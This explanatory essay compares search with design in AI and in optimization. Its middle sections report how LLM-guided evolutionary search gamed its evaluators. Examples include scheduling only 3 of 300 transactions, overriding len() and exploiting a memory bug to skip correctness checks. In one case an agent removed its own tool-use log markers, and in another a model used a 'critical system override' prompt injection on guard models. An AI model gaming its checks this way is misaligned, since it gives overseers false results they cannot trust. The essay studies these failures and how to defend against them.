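Lion's original results included a fivefold reduction in computation on one image task. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned every optimizer they compared and found no such advantage for language models. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but its disadvantage grew with model size.

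The gains from hand-designed optimizers can shrink too. Wen and colleagues found that claims of a twofold speedup for these optimizers often depended on comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Sophia, another hand-designed optimizer, diverged in Semenov and colleagues' long runs with small batches, where Lion was mediocre. People who develop an optimizer on small models, like a search run on small models, keep what works at that size.

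### Could the architecture or the training rule change the goal?

Reinforcement learning rules influence an agent's behaviour more directly than other training rules do. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a rule in *Nature*. It is a neural network that determines how an agent changes its predictions and choices after each experience. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust the rule so that a population of agents learning from it would earn more reward. The rule they found on 57 Atari games beat the existing hand-designed rules on those games and outperformed several leading ones on games not used in the search.

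Some of the new games came from Procgen, a collection that includes CoinRun with the coin in its usual place. A high score is evidence that the rule can train competent agents in unfamiliar games, but we can't tell from the score which goal the agents learned.

There is some evidence that architecture can affect which rule a network learns when more than one fits its training data. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front". In a sentence such as "the dog that can swim has barked", the first rule would move "can" and the second would move "has". Networks with different architectures generalized differently, and only those with a built-in tree structure consistently applied the second rule, which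 is the grammatical one. But people had designed all of these architectures, and the networks learned rules for rewriting sentences, not goals.

There is less evidence about training algorithms. Wen and colleagues found that training loss and loss on new text followed roughly the same pattern for all their optimizers, but two agents with equal losses can have different goals. Langosco's and Shah's groups trained agents in CoinRun with different hand-designed algorithms, and both got agents that mostly ignored the coin, but neither group tested an algorithm found by search.

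Brown and Young's mazes would suit a direct test. Researchers could train agents on the same ambiguous reward, some with hand-made architectures and some with ones found by search, and compare which objects the agents then prefer. They could also hold the architecture fixed and compare a hand-designed training rule with the one from *Nature*. Each combination would need many separately trained agents, because chance differences between training runs could otherwise look like an effect of the architecture or the rule.

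## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

The search for Gemini's probes used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model reads existing programs and writes new ones, whereas a genetic algorithm varies them blindly. OpenEvolve is an unofficial open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a simple starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

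1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
2. It sends their code to a language model, along with the description and any advice from the user.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the system stores the program with its score.

A common test problem is to place 26 circles in a 1-by-1 square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Five rows of five circles with radius 0.1, plus a small circle in one of the gaps, give a total of 2.541. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists 2.6340 as the best human result and 2.6358 as AlphaEvolve's.

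The loop combines design and search, because the language model has learned from a great deal of human code and users add their own knowledge. For example, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit. It could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 until they gave it code for a classic construction, after which it reached 2.6390. Selection still depends only on the score, however, so an edit that abandons the task survives if it scores well.

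### Programs that skip the work

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) audited 600 runs of three such systems on five tasks. For comparison, the same language model also wrote thousands of programs independently, with no evolution. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

In one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions for high throughput. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent ones, the largest apparent success of evolution in Oved and colleagues' data, but it exploited the scoring by scheduling only 3 of the 300. When they counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

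*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers evolved rules for discarding most of this cache while keeping the model's answers accurate. Each rule was supposed to rank the tokens and return the top *k*. One mutation deleted the few characters that cut the list to *k* entries, so the rule returned every token. The model then answered with its full cache, and the rule received a high score for compression it had not done.

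The most public case came from Sakana AI, where Lange, Prasad and colleagues used an evolutionary loop to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (*The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). They reported kernels at least as fast as the standard ones on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and more than 50 times for some operations. Within days, outsiders failed to reproduce the speedups. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

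Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists one way this can happen. A kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from memory that has already been used. If the reference program's correct answer is still there, the empty kernel passes and runs very fast.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. Removing tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49 times. Some exploits had produced fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a few results that large can dominate an average. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, however, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the exploits exactly.

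### Programs that deceive the evaluator

Other exploits complete some or all of the task but corrupt the measurement. In Oved and colleagues' Cloudcast task, programs planned how to send data across a network as cheaply as possible. The simulator took the price of each link from the submitted plan instead of from the real network. Some plans delivered all the data but listed false prices, so the simulator calculated only a fraction of the true cost.

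Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function and scored it by numerical integration, which estimates an area from a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimate was wrong. Sims's swimming creatures had exploited the same kind of approximation error.

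*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. It describes exploits as a frequent failure but gives no rate. One user reported a program that created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a list-like object can define the value that `len()` returns for it. If an evaluator uses `len()` to count points, a program can return an object that contains only a few points but has a stated length in the hundreds.

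*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The researchers used this loop to reduce cases in which the agent wrote as though it had used a software tool when it had not. They detected these cases using markers in the log that showed real tool use. One version of the agent stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check then had nothing to detect, and that version scored highly without solving the problem.

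When an evaluator contains a language model, a program can exploit it through the text it sends. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a guessing game in which a program could question a cheap language model about a hidden mathematical function. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain questions made it repeat the formula in its answer. The best programs got it to do this as quickly as possible.

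In a second game, a program could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards, some of whom might lie, and then choose a door for a prize of up to $110. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it won only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood the questions. After trying clearer wording, the model that wrote the programs proposed prompt injection, which is text that overrides another model's instructions. The final program sent a guard a message saying that a "critical system override" required truthful answers, and it won $110 every time.

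All these cases are specification exploitation, but in the guard game, unlike the older cases, the language model described the attack before carrying it out. The variation itself was therefore directed at the score, whereas a genetic algorithm makes random variations and keeps those that score well.

### Which exploits need knowledge of evaluators?

Blind deletion can find many of these exploits because they make a program do less. Examples include scheduling 3 transactions, returning the whole cache and leaving a kernel empty. GenProg found its empty list by deletion.

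The false list length and the override message are much harder to reach by blind variation. The list needs a valid new type, the method Python calls to get a length, and a number the evaluator will accept. A program with only one of these parts earns nothing extra, so selection can't build the exploit a piece at a time. A language model can write the whole exploit in a single edit because it was trained on a great deal of code, including code that tests other code.

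More capable models may find more exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues gave the circle problem to coding agents based on a stronger and a weaker model, and had another agent review every program. In two versions of the experiment, the reviewer flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of the stronger model's programs and none of the weaker model's. Without review, the stronger model's highest score was above 10 billion, which is impossible, while the weaker model's scores were all possible. These results are suggestive, but each version had only two runs. The reviewer was also based on the weaker model, so it might have missed the kinds of exploits that model produces.

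A language model that proposes variations doesn't need to see the evaluator to exploit it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. The audit did not involve evolutionary search, but a search that uses such models can draw on the same ability to guess how a task is scored.

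Readable code makes exploits easier to explain. Thompson never fully worked out how his evolved circuit distinguished two tones, but anyone who knows Python can understand the cache exploit from one deleted expression. In the guard game, comments in the generated code explicitly described the cheap model's weakness.

But somebody has to read the code, and according to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians in their study mostly judged progress from score charts and pictures of the results, and one said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Pictures would reveal overlapping circles, but not the false prices in Cloudcast.

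### How one exploit takes over a population

An exploit can start as a single rare accident. If one program in 1,000 contains an exploit, a run of 200 programs has about an 18% chance of producing one. Across forty such runs, the chance is more than 99.9%, and researchers who report the best program from all forty will probably report one that contains an exploit.

When a model writes programs independently, an exploit in one can spoil the final choice but doesn't affect the others. In an evolutionary search, the program containing the exploit also becomes a parent. The exploit can then spread quickly under settings like those of Ishibashi and colleagues. They divided the population into five separate groups, called islands, of at most five programs each. The search took 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island, which is its single best program, and 30% from the rest.

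Suppose an island keeps its five best programs, and one containing an exploit outscores all the programs without it. If that program has a 70% chance of being the next parent and nine in ten of its offspring keep the exploit, the next program has a 63% chance of containing it. The chance rises as copies accumulate, and the exploit fills the island after five or six new programs on average. After every 50 programs, the search copies the best ones to neighbouring islands, so the exploit soon reaches those too.

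Language models add a second way for exploits to spread. In these experiments, OpenEvolve's prompts included the parent program and five examples: the three highest-scoring programs and two chosen for variety. Once three programs contain the exploit, they fill all three places chosen by score. The model can then copy the exploit from the examples even when the parent doesn't contain it.

Oved and colleagues observed an exploit taking over a search in this way. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score that the exploit produced. In three runs, the exploit filled the entire top of the archive, so the researchers had to drop those runs from the corrected comparison. Removing exploits after a search can therefore leave no usable programs, because the search has spent its budget improving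 or copying the exploits.

### Exact checks and assertions

The safest evaluators check the finished result directly. In Oved and colleagues' audit, the scorers for the circle problem and another geometry problem validated the output and served as controls for the three faulty scorers. But agents could get scores above 10 billion in Ishibashi and colleagues' version of the circle problem, so the protection comes from the evaluator rather than from the problem being mathematical.

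A little geometry is enough to reject such a score. The areas of the circles cannot add up to more than the area of the square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. For 26 circles, it follows that

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Ishibashi and colleagues threw out every score above 3. This test takes almost no computation and can't remove a valid solution, but it would accept a false score of 2.7, which is still higher than the score of any known arrangement. Catching that requires checking that no two circles overlap and that no circle crosses the edges of the square.

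Exact checks can limit what a search finds. Georgiev and colleagues needed to count how often points lie exactly on lines without rounding errors, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, which excludes some arrangements that might be better. They also used AlphaEvolve to find a large three-dimensional sofa that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They estimated its volume at 1.84 but could rigorously guarantee only 1.81. A formal proof gives the most certainty, but AlphaProof, which they used to write computer-checked proofs, succeeded only when the mathematics was fairly simple.

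Where a full check is impractical, an assertion can test one necessary property of the output. Poudel and colleagues now require a token-by-token rule to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates, and the evaluator rejects any other output before it measures accuracy. Such assertions take little time to run, but people often think of them only after an exploit has appeared. Cloudcast's false plans passed the check that all the data arrived and gave the same false cost when rerun, so only a comparison with the real network revealed the fault.

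Restricting the answers of a language model inside an evaluator can close a loophole, but the answers then carry less information. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leaks in their guessing game by letting the cheap model answer only "yes" or "no". The model still often gave wrong answers about complicated functions, so the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

### Reviewing agents

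A reviewing agent can look for exploits that nobody has described in advance, but it uses part of the search budget. Ishibashi and colleagues gave every version of their experiment the same number of tokens. In some versions, the agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Proposing model | Database | Programs per run, without and with review | Best valid score, without and with review |
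|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 742, 568 | 2.63599, 2.63110 |
| Stronger | No | 452, 338 | 2.63599, 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | 90, 87 | 2.63598, 2.61232 |
| Weaker | No | 110, 101 | 2.63586, 2.62721 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the stronger model's results, but the best scores in the table are equal or lower with review. Without review, the simple cut-off at 3 was enough to find an equally good valid solution. Review might matter more in a task with no such cut-off, but this experiment doesn't show that.

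Reviewers also make mistakes, and selection magnifies them. Lange and colleagues tuned language models to detect three kinds of ordinary error in kernels, and the models were 73% to 82% accurate on small balanced sets. Suppose a reviewer looking for exploits were 80% accurate on both exploits and legitimate programs. If a search produced 500 programs, 50 of them exploits, the reviewer would let 10 exploits through and reject 90 legitimate programs. Those 10 exploits could rank highest, and even one would be enough for exploits to start taking over the population.

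Careful checking takes less work if it concentrates on programs that are about to take the lead. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-ran a program only when its score would beat the best valid one so far. This took about six re-runs instead of 200. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies a similar method to Sakana's archive, reviewing the fastest kernel for each problem and moving to the next fastest whenever it finds cheating. A search that did this while running could stop an exploit from becoming a parent.

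People can also review the evaluator before the search begins. AlphaEvolve's interface has an agent that checks a user's setup for known types of loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, especially because a full run can take days, but exploits still commonly appeared later. Zhong and colleagues automate more of the work by using a loop in which one side looks for exploits and the other strengthens the evaluator against them.

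### Hidden checks and new inputs

Hiding the evaluator's code makes cheating harder. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the functions that checked for false tool use. But the agent version that removed the log markers appeared even though those functions were hidden.

Held-out test cases guard against overfitting only if they are also kept out of selection. Poudel and colleagues call the second stage of their evaluation held-out, but its score makes up 75% of the fitness that decides which rules survive. The second stage can reveal a rule that fits only the first, but later rules can adapt to both.

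Several evolved programs failed on new inputs. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that covers an *n*-by-*n* grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple method uses 2*n* − 2 rectangles, but when *n* is a perfect square the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3. For a 36-by-36 grid, that is 45 rectangles instead of 70. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of those, but when the researchers tested one of them on other sizes, it gave inconsistent results.

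As in CoinRun, no test could distinguish the intended behavior from the proxy. However, a program that computes tilings has only a proxy rule, like the networks that ate every other item. The written request also covered more than the score measured, so the evaluator's choice of sizes was a fault in the specification.

An early cache rule had a similar weakness. Poudel and colleagues evolved it while discarding 12% of the cache, and it scored 85.5 on a benchmark. When they discarded 25%, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods, and at 83% it was about 40 points behind. They then changed the information available to the rules and ran the search at 83%. Their new starting rule already scored about 91.2, and evolution raised this only to 91.4, so most of the improvement came from people redesigning the search.

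Evolved programs can also generalize well. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models improve a harness, the program that gives an AI agent its tools and instructions. Each model revised the harness using 160 visible tasks, and the researchers tested the final version on 448 others. All nine revised harnesses scored higher than the original's 29.7, ranging from 35.9 to 46.3.

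With a different model inside the harness, one evolved version raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 while its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. The drop wasn't visible in the overall score because that score is an average. This result comes from a single run.

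## Does being able to explain a design protect it?

People learn little from tests about conditions the tests didn't cover. An engineer who can explain why a system works can also ask whether the explanation still holds in those conditions. *Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) argues that design, unlike search, tends to produce such explanations.

### Construction and factorization

Flint describes design as a loop of two activities. In construction, engineers put materials together and find out how they behave. In factorization, they rearrange what they have built into parts they can describe briefly. A programmer might write a long piece of code that contacts a remote server, get it working, and then move it into a function with a one-line description. The programmer can then use the function without remembering its details.

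Flint calls such a description a "helpful story" if it is simple and accurate. It is accurate if people can treat the part as though it were that simple without harm or surprise. An artefact is comprehensible if it has a helpful story and consists of comprehensible parts, with only a limited amount of extra work joining them. A car meets this definition because its engine and the engine's parts have their own helpful stories. A tree does not meet it, even though biologists have studied trees for centuries.

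On this account, search is construction without factorization. A tangled candidate scores as well as a tidy one that behaves the same way, and there are far more tangled candidates than tidy ones, so a search will usually return a tangled one unless comprehensible candidates score higher. People can test the result, but Flint thinks tests alone justify trust only in simple artefacts. For a complex artefact such as a new aircraft, the US aviation regulator bases its approval on both tests and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

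### A sorting program and a sorting network

Flint's main example is sorting lists of whole numbers when one mistake would kill many people. An engineer could write a program or train a neural network on unlimited examples. The network might pass every test, but the tests include a longest list and a largest number, and the engineer can only guess what happens beyond them. If the network sorts a million random lists without an error, its error rate is probably below about 3 in a million, but only for lists generated the same way.

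We can sometimes prove that a hand-written program works even on inputs that nobody has tried. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. If the first *k* items are in order, the next insertion puts the first *k* + 1 in order. A single item is always in order, so the program sorts lists of every length.

This argument depends on assumptions that people can check before they use the program somewhere new. One is that comparisons are consistent, so that if *a* is larger than *b* and *b* is larger than *c*, then *a* is larger than *c*. Many programming languages have a "not a number" value for the result of calculations such as 0/0, and it is neither larger nor smaller than anything. A typical insertion sort leaves the list "3, not a number, 1" unchanged, with 3 ahead of 1. Anyone who knows the argument can predict this failure without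 running the program.

Explaining a design can expose a proxy goal. Anyone who reads Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun script can see that the coin's position doesn't affect what it does, but researchers had to move the coin to find out how the trained agent would behave.

Sorting is a favourable example for design, as Flint acknowledges, because people already know how to write a sorting program. Nobody knew how to hand-write a program that tells cats from dogs, but search produced one. One commenter on Flint's essay objected that engineers should not build a system in which a single sorting error is fatal. A backup can protect against errors that nobody can explain, as long as it doesn't make the same ones.

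### Explanations that turned out to be false

Even for sorting, a published explanation can be wrong. Tim Peters wrote the sorting method TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java later adopted it. TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order and merges them. According to its documentation, each stretch waiting to be merged is always longer than the next two combined. The lengths therefore grow so quickly that a few dozen places in memory are enough to track the stretches in any practical list.

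In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove Java's version correct and found that the rule could fail. The code sometimes restored it for the latest stretches but left it broken for an earlier one. The researchers built a list of 67,108,864 items that needed more places than the program had reserved, which made it crash. Ordinary testing had missed the fault for years. The false explanation was still useful because it contained a precise claim that the researchers could try to prove.

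Flint had a similar experience with a script for Google's cloud service. The service returned error code 403, which by convention means the user lacks permission. Flint spent some time changing how the script logged in, then found by experiment that the service also used this code for projects that did not exist. Flint had assumed the convention applied and had not read the documentation.

An accurate explanation of a design doesn't protect it if nobody consults the explanation when conditions change, as happened when engineers reused Ariane 4's software on the faster Ariane 5.

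### Is design just another kind of search?

Several commenters told Flint that design itself involves search, because designers try out ideas in their heads, test prototypes and copy what worked before. Flint had looked for such search while writing the cloud script, stopping every ten minutes to make notes over about five hours. The work felt like following known recipes and not much like optimization. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person doing a routine task, and Flint concedes that a search could have happened unconsciously.

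*Engineering is evolution* (Castle, Stock and Gorochowski, 2024) places all engineering methods on a single spectrum with two axes: the number of variants people can test at once and the number of design cycles. The product of the two is the method's exploratory power, so ten cycles of 1,000 variants give 10,000.

One example is a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how often a cell reads a gene. A promoter of 100 DNA letters has 4^100, or about 10^60, possible sequences, so no method can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Methods succeed by using results from earlier rounds of testing and prior knowledge to narrow the options.

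| Method | Variants at once | Cycles | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Beyond astronomical | Beyond astronomical | No prior knowledge |
| Continuous evolution in bacteria | Very many | Hundreds or thousands | A way to make survival depend on the promoter |
| Directed evolution with screening | Hundreds or thousands | A moderate number | An imperfect promoter to start from |
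| Traditional design | Few | Few | Models, experience and intuition |
| An all-knowing designer | 1 | 1 | Complete knowledge |

The spectrum includes mixtures, such as the swarm searches over human-written modules, that fit poorly into Flint's two categories. But it measures how much testing a method needs, and a method can need little testing without producing an explanation. A designer's intuition and a starting sequence that happens to work both count as prior knowledge, although neither provides an argument that anyone can check. A language model that writes a good program on the first attempt would be close to traditional design on both axes, whether or not anyone understood the program.

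Castle and colleagues also support part of Flint's case. They point out that people can work on a rocket's fuel and its navigation system separately, because engineers make each level of a machine understandable without the others. The levels of a living thing are so interconnected that a small mutation can have wide effects.

People can sometimes explain the result of a search too. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* describes how the architect Antoni Gaudí hung weights from ropes and let gravity find shapes for his buildings. Architects using computers later found almost identical shapes. A hanging rope carries only tension, so the same curve turned upside down carries only compression, which stone withstands well. An architect who knows why the shape works can check that the building's loads have the same proportions as the weights.

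### When evolution produces modules

Flint expected search to produce tangles, yet living things have cells, organs and other fairly separate parts. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon investigated this in 2005 by evolving logic circuits. When they kept the goal fixed, the circuits became tangled, as usually happens with genetic algorithms. They then switched the goal every 20 generations between tasks that combined the same sub-tasks in different ways. One pair of goals, for four inputs, was

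goal 1: (*X* XOR *Y*) AND (*Z* XOR *W*)

goal 2: (*X* XOR *Y*) OR (*Z* XOR *W*)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goals require different outputs for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal gets half the answers wrong for the other. A circuit with a separate part for each XOR can switch goals by changing only its last step. The circuits that evolved under switching goals developed these separate parts. They also reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal, even though their goal changed every 20 generations.

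Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A small calculation shows why related goals can favour separate parts. Suppose a system has two inputs and two outputs:

*y*₁ = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂

*y*₂ = *cx*₁ + *dx*₂

If the goal is to turn inputs (1, 1) into outputs (1, 1), setting all four numbers to 0.5 works but mixes the inputs completely. If the system must also turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), the only solution is *a* = *d* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, which keeps the two channels separate. The second goal acts like a distinguishing case for structures, because it rules out the mixed one.

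Modules can evolve even when the goal stays the same. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Clune and colleagues, who evolved neural networks to recognize objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel retina. Selecting for performance alone produced non-modular networks that were slow to adapt to new environments. When the researchers also penalized connections, the networks were significantly more modular after 25,000 generations with the same goal.

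Varying goals don't always have this effect either. In the gene network model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, targets alternated, but modularity did not increase for any combination of settings. Nor did it increase in a version where only half of each target mattered to the contest between hosts and parasites.

Modules also protect a system against only some changes. A circuit with parts for *X* XOR *Y* and *Z* XOR *W* can adapt quickly to a goal that combines their outputs in a new way, but it has no such advantage if the new goal needs *X* XOR *Z*. Someone still has to work out what each part does to know which changes are safe. Flint made this point in reply to a commenter, saying that a system needs stories as well as modules to be comprehensible.

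### Explaining a trained network afterwards

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They have made progress, but Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's research up to late 2025, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Even much smaller networks are hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some of them are given a list of numbers and must find the position of the second largest, a task close to sorting. ARC used what it learned from three of these networks to build better ones by hand.

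| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly | 99% |

The smallest network can be explained in the way Flint wanted. It chooses between two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁ based on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive coefficients that vary between regions of inputs. When the two numbers are close together, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can make a mistake only if the numbers differ by less than roughly that proportion.

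This network therefore handles every pair of different whole numbers up to 1,000 correctly, but can confuse 5,000 with 5,001. Testing it only on whole numbers up to 1,000 would reveal no errors. The explanation also shows that size alone doesn't cause the errors, because multiplying both inputs by the same positive number never changes the network's choice.

ARC's strict test for full understanding counts the bits of surprise an explanation leaves, where one bit corresponds to a fact that could equally well have gone either way. For the smallest network, ARC checked ten signs and eight comparisons of size, which add one bit each. It also checked two near-equalities, each to within 1 part in 2^11, which add 11 bits each and bring the total to 40. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. ARC considers it plausible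 that the explanation meets this condition.

This method checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially as the calculation gets longer. In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden units compute (for example, the largest number seen so far in the input). Most of the others have many more strong connections. ARC could not use this partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as it could by running the network on random examples.

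Explaining how a trained network works can also show which conditions it depends on. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studies small networks that sort lists, processing each number mainly with information from the next larger one. Which specialized parts a network develops depends on the typical gap between neighbouring numbers in the training lists and on how much the gaps vary. Someone planning to use such a network on other lists would therefore know to test first whether it still works when the gaps are different.

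Researchers disagree about whether to aim for full explanations of large models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its methods by whether they help with safety-related tasks on current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Partial explanations can still help people monitor a model or change its behaviour, but nobody can yet list the conditions under which a large language model will keep behaving as intended, as an engineer can for insertion sort.

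### Training a network to be explainable

People can seek an explanation during training, not only afterwards. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied to Flint that people can make an inspection tool part of the training objective. The search would then favour networks that the tool can explain.

But a search can exploit a measure of explainability, as it can any other specification. In a 2018 study that Flint discusses, Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would predict their outputs well. On one task, the tree agreed with the network in about 85–90% of test cases. Flint objects that the training made the outputs resemble a tree's without making the inner workings any clearer. At that rate of agreement, the tree would wrongly explain 100 to 150 of every 1,000 decisions,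 and these are the ones a doctor would most want explained.

*Transparency Trichotomy* predicts that any simple measure of transparency will become less reliable when a search optimizes it. It suggests training only for broad properties that are fairly easy to satisfy, which reduces the pressure to exploit the measure but also limits what people learn. It also warns that even if people can usually understand a type of system, they may not understand the best example a search finds, as happened with Thompson's evolved circuit.

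Cynthia Rudin proposes using only models that are simple enough to read. She argues that many models are usually about equally accurate on a limited set of data, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Proxy goals also arise because many models can fit the same data. Flint thinks Rudin's approach is too restrictive, because people can understand a complicated machine if it comes with a good manual.

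Flint proposes automating design, so that computers produce artefacts together with the stories that explain them. In the exchange *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, one participant concedes that search was far outperforming design in AI. Language models that write code have since narrowed the gap between search and design, because they can produce a program along with comments that explain it. Such comments were accurate in AlphaEvolve's guard game, but selection does nothing to keep them accurate, because the evaluator scores only the program.

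### Proof without understanding

Formal verification can guarantee that a program meets a requirement even when nobody understands the program. People state the requirement mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. For sorting, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input, which rules out GenProg's empty list. The proof is as valid for a tangled program found by search as for one a person planned, although a tidy program is usually easier to prove correct.

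Verification also works on some neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 hidden units, which is tiny compared with a language model. The researchers proved several properties for whole ranges of inputs, without explaining how the networks reached their advice.

A proof that a program is correct applies in practice only if its assumptions hold on the real machine. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining section. The programmer Jon Bentley included a correctness proof in a well-known book, and Java's library found the middle the same way he did, by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that this method fails on lists of more than about a billion items. The proof had treated whole numbers as unlimited,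 but in Java the sum can exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest value a standard whole number can hold, and become negative.

The requirement itself also has to be right, and writing a correct requirement is far easier for a sorting program than for a helpful assistant. Proving that a design meets its requirement can't show that the requirement leaves something out. A proof that MCAS always followed its written rule would not have prevented either 737 MAX crash.

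## Is natural selection a good guide to the goals of trained AI systems?

Nobody can yet state exactly what a large AI system should pursue, or prove that it does pursue it, so people who try to predict such a system's goals look for precedents, often citing human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this precedent in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter addresses, among other questions, why an AI trained to be helpful would come to want the wrong things.

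### From sweetness and sex to AI

Natural selection favours genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives who share its genes. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and sexual desire led to children. People now satisfy the first with calorie-free sweeteners and the second with contraception, knowing that neither helps them reproduce. The argument about AI has four premises:

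- Natural selection kept whatever raised fitness.
- It produced people who pursue other things, such as sweetness, sex and status, which used to go along with fitness.
- When conditions changed, people went on pursuing these things competently, even where they no longer led to fitness.
- AI training is also a search that keeps whatever scores well, and nobody plans the goals of the result.

By analogy with natural selection, a trained AI may have goals that differ from its training objective. In this analogy, sexual desire is a proxy goal that led to reproduction in our ancestors' surroundings, which correspond to the training conditions. Contraception now lets people satisfy that desire without reproducing. Singh and colleagues' agents found more food when opening boxes was rewarding in itself, which illustrates why selection might favour a proxy goal.

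Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagined agents that care only about fitness. They would eat because they had worked out that they needed food to reproduce, and would refuse candy once it became harmful. Natural selection didn't produce such agents, partly because it is hard to build a mind that reasons so well about consequences.

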